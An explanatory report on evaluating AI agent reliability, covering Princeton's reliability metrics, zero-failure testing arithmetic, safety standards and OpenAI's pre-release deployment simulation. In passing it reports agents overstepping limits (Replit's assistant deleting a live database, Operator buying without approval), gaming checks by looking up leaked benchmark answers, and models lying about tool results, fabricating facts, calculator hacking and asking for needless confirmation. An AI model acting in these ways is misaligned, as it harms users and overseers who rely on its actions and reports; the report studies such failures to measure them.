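For predictability, the agent rates its confidence in each result. An agent that gives 70% for every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated. But its ratings can't help anyone decide which refunds a person should check, because they are the same for good and bad results. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. If *c*ᵢ is the agent's confidence on task *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

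*P* = 1 − (1/*T*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

An agent that is 90% confident earns 0.99 for a task it solves and 0.19 for a task it fails. It can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

The safety score combines the frequency of violations with their severity:

*S* = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule on 6.4% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

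Overall reliability is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a hard constraint to check separately, because the danger lies in rare, severe events, which an average would hide. For example, including safety as a fourth dimension would raise GPT-5.5's overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90, although the agent broke a rule on about one task in sixteen.

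Even the separate safety score can make serious failures look minor. A violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst kind counts only four times as much as the mildest. In the earlier example of two refund agents, an ordinary failure cost $1 and a serious one cost $2,000. A retailer using this score should replace the weights with its own costs, or just count the serious violations.

### The test protocol

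The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 have faults, which are described on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the smaller set. For example, some answer keys require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel.

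Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its word choices. Results still varied, partly because a busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which slightly changes the rounding in its calculations.

To test robustness, the researchers made two kinds of changes that a competent clerk would hardly notice. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences of real users. They also renamed data fields and changed formats, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

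The fault test exposed agents to few lasting failures. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. But in the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. The agent therefore meets a lasting failure on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%. If it makes ten calls per task, roughly four in five tasks will have no lasting failures. A high score shows that an agent copes with occasional errors, but not that it would cope if the order database went down for an afternoon.

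*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also builds on pass^k, but applies changes in wording and tool faults at several levels of intensity. Testing at several levels can show where an agent's performance starts to collapse, which testing at a single fault rate can't.

When an agent finished a task, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the whole conversation in view. They then used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules, such as failing to verify a customer's identity or refunding the wrong amount.

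### Results

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy improved quickly. They found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

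The table compares some older models with their successors. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT-5.2 figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
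| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 |

As of 25 November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so the tracker had no results for models released after that.

Consistency was one of the weaker dimensions. Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

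Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to tool faults and changed formats, but rewording the prompts lowered their accuracy more. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, prompt robustness ranges from 1.00 down to 0.66, so one agent lost about a third of its accuracy when the same questions were worded differently. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web the same misreading can start a completely different search.

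Calibration has improved noticeably. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, and an agent that assigned its confidence at random would score 0.5. Newer models are therefore better at estimating how often they succeed than at identifying the tasks they have failed.

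The newest models generally broke fewer rules, but more accurate models didn't always do so. GPT-5.5 solved far more τ-bench tasks than GPT-5.2, yet it broke a rule on 6.4% of tasks, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.2. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows no sign of improvement.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability depends partly on the scale. Even the worst agent has an overall reliability of 0.69, so no agent could gain more than about 0.31, whereas accuracy has more room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of each shortfall from a perfect score a new model removes. By this measure, reliability lagged only slightly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, where the failure rate on τ-bench fell by about half and the shortfall in reliability fell by about 40%. It lagged much more between Gemini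 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the failure rate on GAIA also halved but the shortfall in reliability fell by less than a fifth.

The reliability scores also partly measure accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. An agent that nearly always succeeds can't be very inconsistent. If an agent's accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

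The Brier score also rises with accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem more predictable just by solving more tasks. Predictability accounts for almost two-thirds of GPT-5.5's gain in overall reliability over GPT-5.2. Some of that gain reflects better calibration, but some is the rise in accuracy counted a second time. This strengthens the case that reliability lags, because the improvement in reliability apart from accuracy must be smaller than the measured gain.

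Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that today's agents are far from perfect and that two equally accurate agents can still fail in different ways, as agents A and B do. But accuracy and consistency start to overlap well below 100% accuracy, so comparing two agents' consistency is most informative when their accuracy is similar.

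The temperature settings may also have made some newer models look less consistent. Models that reason at length before answering don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran them on default settings, which probably allow more variation than a temperature of zero. The researchers instead caution that tests at zero may overstate how consistent an agent would be at the higher temperature that gives its best accuracy.

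In *New Paper*, an essay on an early version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they might be wrong. They admit that the choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick metrics that happened to show slow progress. They also note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, but the essay gives no data for that expectation.

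According to the essay, an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability became unimportant. The best average accuracy on the tracker is 80%, so the way an agent fails still matters a great deal to a retailer choosing among agents like these, whether or not reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy.

### Where the scores mislead

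An agent that refuses every refund request is perfectly consistent. If it also reports zero confidence each time, its Brier score is perfect too. Real agents can also score well on measures of reliability while failing most of their tasks. The weakest agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of the tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent that solved 79.2%. On τ-bench, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5% and a robustness of 0.98 for that model. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on almost two-thirds of the tasks, yet its overall reliability was 0.70.

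A release criterion that required only an overall reliability of 0.7 would therefore admit an agent that fails four out of five customers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting both reliability and accuracy. Pass^k avoids the problem because an agent has to succeed to score well on it.

Running each task only five times makes agents look more consistent than they are. Five attempts by agent B will sometimes all succeed by luck, and a task where that happens scores 1. With *K* runs per task, the expected score for a task is

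(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*.

For agent B, this gives 0.16 + 0.17, or about 0.33, which is double the true figure. With 50 runs per task, the result would be about 0.18.

Princeton has already corrected this metric once, after four readers noticed a mistake. The original formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so four successes out of five scored as badly as an even split. Princeton explains that the new formula describes only the observed runs and doesn't estimate the result over many more. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a retailer cares about future runs. To correct for the inflation, the retailer can multiply the score's shortfall from 1 by *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 1.25 for five runs. Agent B's expected score then returns to 0.16. The same correction lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency from 0.83 to 0.79 on τ-bench and from 0.60 to 0.50 on GAIA.

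Errors in the answer key can also distort the results. An agent that handles a request correctly and confidently will seem overconfident if the key is wrong. Princeton tested one version of GPT-5.2 on all 50 airline tasks and on the 26 sound ones. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports calibration of 0.68 and accuracy of 51.6% on the full set, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.81 and 67.7% on the sound tasks. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, but a company that saw only the lower figures might spend months trying to fix overconfidence that was partly due to errors in the test.

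GAIA had the opposite fault, because agents could look up the answers. Princeton researchers found that a file the agents could access contained the correct answer to each task, and that many agents had gone straight to online copies of the benchmark. They blocked both sources for the final version. An agent that looks up its answers can appear accurate, consistent and justifiably confident, so repeated runs don't protect against leaked answers.

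The equal weights in the overall score are a choice, and different weights can reverse a ranking. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.78. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the Gemini model. If consistency counted double, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead by about 0.77 to 0.74. Differences this small mean little whatever the weights, particularly on τ-bench, where a single task changes accuracy by almost four points.

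A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open peer reviews, praised the preprint but objected that it gave companies no principled way to choose their own weights. The reviewer suggested basing them on whether an agent's actions are reversible, whether a person supervises it and how much is at stake. The researchers say that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be very consistent but of little use. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets a developer choose the weights after seeing the results. The retailer should fix them beforehand, like the rest of its release criterion, or set a separate threshold for each metric and not use the average.

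The review also raises the concern that the twelve metrics may overlap so much that the overall score counts the same quality twice. Accuracy affects both consistency and the Brier score, which is a good reason to think this happens. The review also objects that the agents rate their own confidence, since the wording of a question can sway their answers. Rabanser and colleagues defend self-rating as the only practical method for most companies, which can't inspect a commercial model's internals. The review's doubts about using a language model to judge harm are harder to answer. In Im's customer-service experiments, a judge model passed most of the forbidden changes, which suggests that a good compliance score may partly reflect violations the judge missed.

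Finally, the two benchmarks cover only a small sample of the work that agents do, and neither covers fields such as medicine or law. Even between these two, GPT-5.5's consistency varied, from 0.84 on τ-bench to 0.61 on GAIA. The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, although a company can greatly change an agent's behaviour by adding retries, fallbacks or human approval steps.

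### From reliability scores to a release decision

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed pilot to live use. They argue that their metrics could have given early warning of several public failures, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and another in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval. Because they matched each incident with a metric in hindsight, this suggests that the metrics are relevant but is weak evidence that a company running the tests beforehand would have seen the problem and held back the release.

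The researchers also warn against misuse of their work. A developer can raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults. For instance, it could make an agent perfectly consistent by storing its first answer to each request and repeating it, even if that answer was wrong. An agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users don't share. And a company might use good scores to justify a premature release if it treated reliability as sufficient when it is only necessary. They therefore recommend using the tests in addition to human oversight, trials in a closed environment and monitoring after release.

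Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that none of their twelve metrics gives a probability of working without failure, as an engineering reliability figure would. For AI agents in general, there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, what mix of requests to expect or which conditions to assume. They present their metrics as a workable start while the field settles those questions.

The retailer is in a better position because its release criterion already settles these questions for its own returns desk. It could run 200 past requests five times each, with some reworded and some run with a failing tool. This would show which kinds of request produce different results on different days, but not whether wrong payments are rare enough.

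## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

### The zero-failure rule

Even 1,000 test requests without a wrong payment wouldn't show that the refund agent meets the retailer's limit of 1 in 1,000. An agent that made wrong payments at that rate would have a 37% chance of making none in those 1,000 requests, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

If an agent fails on a share *p* of requests, its chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the retailer needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

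(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

This takes 299 failure-free tests for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000.

A single failure raises the requirement. If the test allows one, the chance of passing includes the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, allowing one failure instead of none raises the number of tests from 299 to 473. The retailer has to choose between these plans in advance. If it plans 299 tests but extends to 473 if it sees one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

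A zero-failure test also rejects many good agents. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the 2,995-request test. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is only 74%. A test of about 10,500 requests that allows up to five wrong payments protects equally well against bad agents, and an agent at a tenth of the permitted rate would pass it more than 99% of the time. Whether the extra 7,500 requests are worth paying for depends on what the retailer loses by rejecting a good agent.

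An agent can also pass by becoming more cautious. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkouts. The researchers set the cut-off just above the highest age the software estimated for anyone under 18, so that no minor in the test got through. In a simulation with 600 minors, the cut-off was 26.9 years, and staff would have had to check about 29% of the adults. The researchers warn that choosing the cut-off after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is. A retailer would run the same risk if it had its agent refer more requests to staff until the test showed no wrong payments.

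### Rare failures at large scale

A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 100,000 would fail 1,000 times a day. The 300,000 tests needed to support that failure rate equal about four minutes of its traffic. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, the developer would need about 300 million failure-free tests. If grading a conversation takes one minute, people would need 5,000 hours to grade the smaller test and 5 million hours for the larger one.

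### Tests that match real use

The arithmetic holds only if the tests are a random sample of the requests that the agent will receive. Some of these requests can be harder than others, because *p* is then the average failure rate across all of them.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on randomly chosen German pets would be 90.7%.

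Both testers could have found the right figure by reweighting their results to match expected use. If category *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of real use and the system fails on a share *f*ₖ of the tests in that category, the estimated failure rate is

Σ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ.

For the pets, this is 4/7 × 5% + 3/7 × 15%, or 9.3%.

Reweighting can't make up for missing tests. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 3,000 failure-free tests involve customers who paid with two cards, but 20% of real requests will. A hundred failure-free tests rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so two-card requests alone could lead to wrong payments on almost 6 in every 1,000 requests. The retailer would do better to give risky categories a larger share of the tests than they have of real use, and then weight the results back down. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the operating conditions into finer categories until the failure rate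 is about the same throughout each one. He admits that nobody can do this systematically for a complex system, but argues that a rough model of the mix is better than none.

Some requests will fall outside everything the retailer has tested. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the worst and count every such use as a failure. If *q* is the share of use outside the tested conditions and *f* is the upper limit on the failure rate inside them, the limit for all use is

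*f*(1 − *q*) + *q*.

If 1 in 2,000 refund requests falls outside the tested conditions, those requests could use up half of the retailer's allowance of 1 failure in 1,000. The retailer then needs about 6,000 failure-free tests to show that failures on the remaining requests stay within the other half. If 1 in 1,000 requests falls outside the tested conditions, no amount of testing is enough, because those requests could use up the whole allowance.

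The retailer can instead stop the agent from handling unfamiliar requests, for example by checking the customer's language and the value of the order. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car that uses GPS to detect that it has left the country where engineers tested its recognition of stop signs. They recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but doubt that anyone can yet reliably estimate how much these detectors catch.

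### Dependent tests and faulty graders

The retailer's 1,000 failure-free runs might consist of 200 requests run five times each. If the agent always handles a given request the same way, the repeats add no evidence, and the result supports only a failure rate below about 1.5%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 separate requests. Rewording the same request many times creates a similar problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) faced this problem with video from cars, where one frame looks much like the next. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, they assumed that a frame counts as new evidence only after the car has moved 1 to 10 metres.

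A grader that misses failures also weakens the test. If it catches a share *d* of wrong payments, an agent with a failure rate of *p* will appear to fail at a rate of *pd*, and the number of failure-free tests needed rises to about 3/(*pd*). With a grader that caught one wrong payment in 11, as Im's first judge model did at its best, the retailer would need about 33,000 tests. False alarms do less damage if they are few, because staff can recheck the conversations the grader marked as failures.

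The grader's error rate therefore has to be well below the failure rate the test is meant to measure. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a test must show with 99.99% confidence that a stop-sign detector misses fewer than 1 sign in 500. On 100,000 test images, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149. If people have labelled 0.1% of the images wrongly, and each wrong label might hide a miss, the detector has to miss fewer than 64 to pass. With wrong labels on 0.2% of the images, even a perfect score couldn't show that the detector met the target.

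### Attackers and updates

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't show how often the agent will fail when someone is looking for a weakness. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the agent pay a stranger. The retailer's 2,995 tests would probably miss it, but a fraudster who found the phrase could use it every time and share it with others. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) lists deliberate attacks among the typical causes of AI failures. The retailer should limit its statistical claim to ordinary customers and rely on red teaming for evidence about fraudsters.

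The result also applies only to the version that the retailer tested. In ordinary software, a programmer who repairs one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse without limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without failure. Neural networks are even harder to repair because, as Wiesbrock explains, developers can't find and correct the one place where the network went wrong. Retraining the model may change its behaviour on requests it used to handle well. If the retailer's supplier replaces the model every three months, the retailer may need a new set of 2,995 tests each time.

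### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced these limits long before modern AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Requirements this strict are reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

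Some engineers hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from how much it has improved as programmers removed its faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six programs. Even if the model's predictions were right, finding the last fault that programmers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Further testing improves reliability less and less because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

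Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in tests. They set this case aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second, but it describes many AI agents. Copies of the refund agent running in parallel could attempt a year's requests overnight. Finding enough realistic requests and grading the results correctly would then be a bigger obstacle than time.

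Developers can't speed up tests of cars on real roads in this way. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to cover to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so under the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. The table gives the miles needed for three claims, at 95% confidence.

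| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate, if that is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

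At the mileage in the last row, a car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. The death rate with human drivers also fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so the standard may change during testing.

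Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving before release can't alone show that driverless cars prevent deaths. They recommend adding simulations and pilot programmes, and revising regulations as evidence accumulates. Passenger services such as Waymo's can collect miles much faster than test fleets, but only after release. Injuries and crashes are common enough to provide earlier evidence, although a car that crashes less often doesn't necessarily kill fewer people.

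### Safety integrity levels

Many industries set reliability targets according to how much harm a failure could do. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. It limits the chance of failure per use for systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for systems that operate continuously. The approximate limits in the table come from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), and the amounts of testing follow from the zero-failure rule.

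| Level | Failures per use | Failure-free uses needed | Failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The strictest level for aircraft software allows one-tenth of the hourly failure rate allowed at level 4 of IEC 61508. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software, although another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

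In 2020, Lohn found that the best image classifiers misclassified more than 1 image in 100, which put them at level 1 at best. A classifier that processed ten images a second would have to be 99.999997% accurate to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding aviation target in Lohn's comparison. AI models have improved a lot since then, but agents attempt harder tasks than labelling images. GPT-5.5 failed about 20% of the airline tasks in Princeton's tests, so it would need to fail about 200 times less often to reach 1 in 1,000. This comparison is rough because the standard concerns dangerous failures, and most failed airline tasks endanger nobody. The levels also apply to a complete safety function, so a company can use an unreliable component if the rest of the system catches its errors.

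### Using prior evidence

The retailer may know more about the agent than its test results, and Bayesian methods make it possible to count that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini start with an assessor who has no prior information. After *t*₀ failure-free requests, this assessor's probability of no failure in the next *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 3,000 requests without a failure, the retailer therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 without one. It has a 95% chance of getting through only the next 158 without one.

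In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence counts as *b* extra failure-free requests, and the probability of *t* more requests without failure, after *t*₀ without one, becomes (*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). The value of *b* is hard to justify. Nine thousand good results from an earlier version would help only if the new one behaves similarly. Even a perfect record from a supplier gives limited support. If a development method has produced ten good systems in ten attempts and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next will be good is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini also show that if an assessor tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million more without failure, the assessor must practically have believed this before the test.

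In a full Bayesian analysis, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only one or two beliefs about the failure rate, then use the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

Suppose the retailer believes, with probability θ, that the agent makes wrong payments on at most 1 in 10,000 requests. It has no other view. In the least favourable case, a good agent fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 requests, and a bad one fails just more often than the limit of 1 in 1,000, where it is hardest to detect. After *n* failure-free tests, the probability that the agent meets the limit is at least

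θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ].

After 2,995 tests, a retailer that starts with a θ of 50% reaches 94%, while one that starts at 10% reaches only 62%. Under the costs assumed earlier, a release is justified only if the probability is above 90%, so the same test result would justify a release for the first retailer but not the second. To reach 95%, a retailer needs about 1,730 tests if it starts at 80%, 3,270 if it starts at 50% and 5,710 if it starts at 10%.

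The method is conservative only about what the retailer leaves unstated. It doesn't protect against an inflated θ or tests that don't match real use. For conventional software, the starting belief can be that the program has no faults, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) discusses how to assess that property. That belief isn't plausible for a language model, which should always be expected to give some wrong answers.

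### Independent backups

A backup can greatly reduce the testing needed if it fails independently of the main system. Suppose the retailer pays a refund only when two agents both approve it. If each wrongly approves 1 request in 32 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve about 1 in 1,000. The retailer could test each agent on fewer than 120 requests, whereas testing the pair directly would take 2,995. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated a similar saving for systems that detect other road users. In their most favourable case, using two independent systems reduced the number of labelled video frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million.

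If the two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ and each agent fails at a low rate *p*, both fail together at a rate of about

ρ*p* + *p*².

With a correlation of 0.6, the retailer's two agents would both be wrong on about 1 request in 50, which is 20 times the limit. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. Training the networks on different data lowered the correlation, but using different designs barely changed it. Training them specifically to make unrelated errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. These were small academic experiments, and correlations between large language models may differ. But two agents built on similar training data could easily misread the same request in the same way.

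Having different people write each version of a program doesn't guarantee that the versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone.

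The retailer also can't easily prove independence by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

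For the refund agent, a spending limit written in ordinary code is a more promising backup than a second language model. Programmers can check a short rule line by line, and no wording in a customer's message can override it. A $200 limit would prevent the $2,000 mistake, though the agent could still pay a stranger $40.

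## Can a developer predict failures in use before release?

A developer that already has millions of users can replay their past conversations using an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave in use. This method is called deployment simulation, and OpenAI published its version in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and compared its forecasts with what the models did after release.

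### How a simulation works

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with its current model. It cuts off each conversation after the sampled message, and the candidate model writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't yet tracking. The developer adds any that matter to its list and writes instructions for a grader, another language model, to detect each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, which the developer can publish and use in its release decision. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the forecasts were. The grader's instructions are frozen before the forecast is made because,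 if the definition of a lie changed between the two measurements, a match between them would be weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

A retailer could do the same with old returns chats by having its new agent answer the customers' messages. Each kind of request would then appear as often as real customers make it, so the retailer wouldn't have to guess, for example, how many people pay with two cards.

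### Forecasts and results

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished work. The researchers also made forecasts in hindsight for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, the true rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the six cases the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt and the test therefore predicted no change. Excluding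 extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

Before release, a developer can see which large changes the simulation predicts but can't know which rates will change a lot. The simulation's record when it predicts a large change is therefore probably the more useful one for deciding on a release. Based on the rates in the paper's appendix, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10.

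The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

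The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But over all 20 categories, its forecasts were not significantly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). They were closer to the truth in 11 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9.

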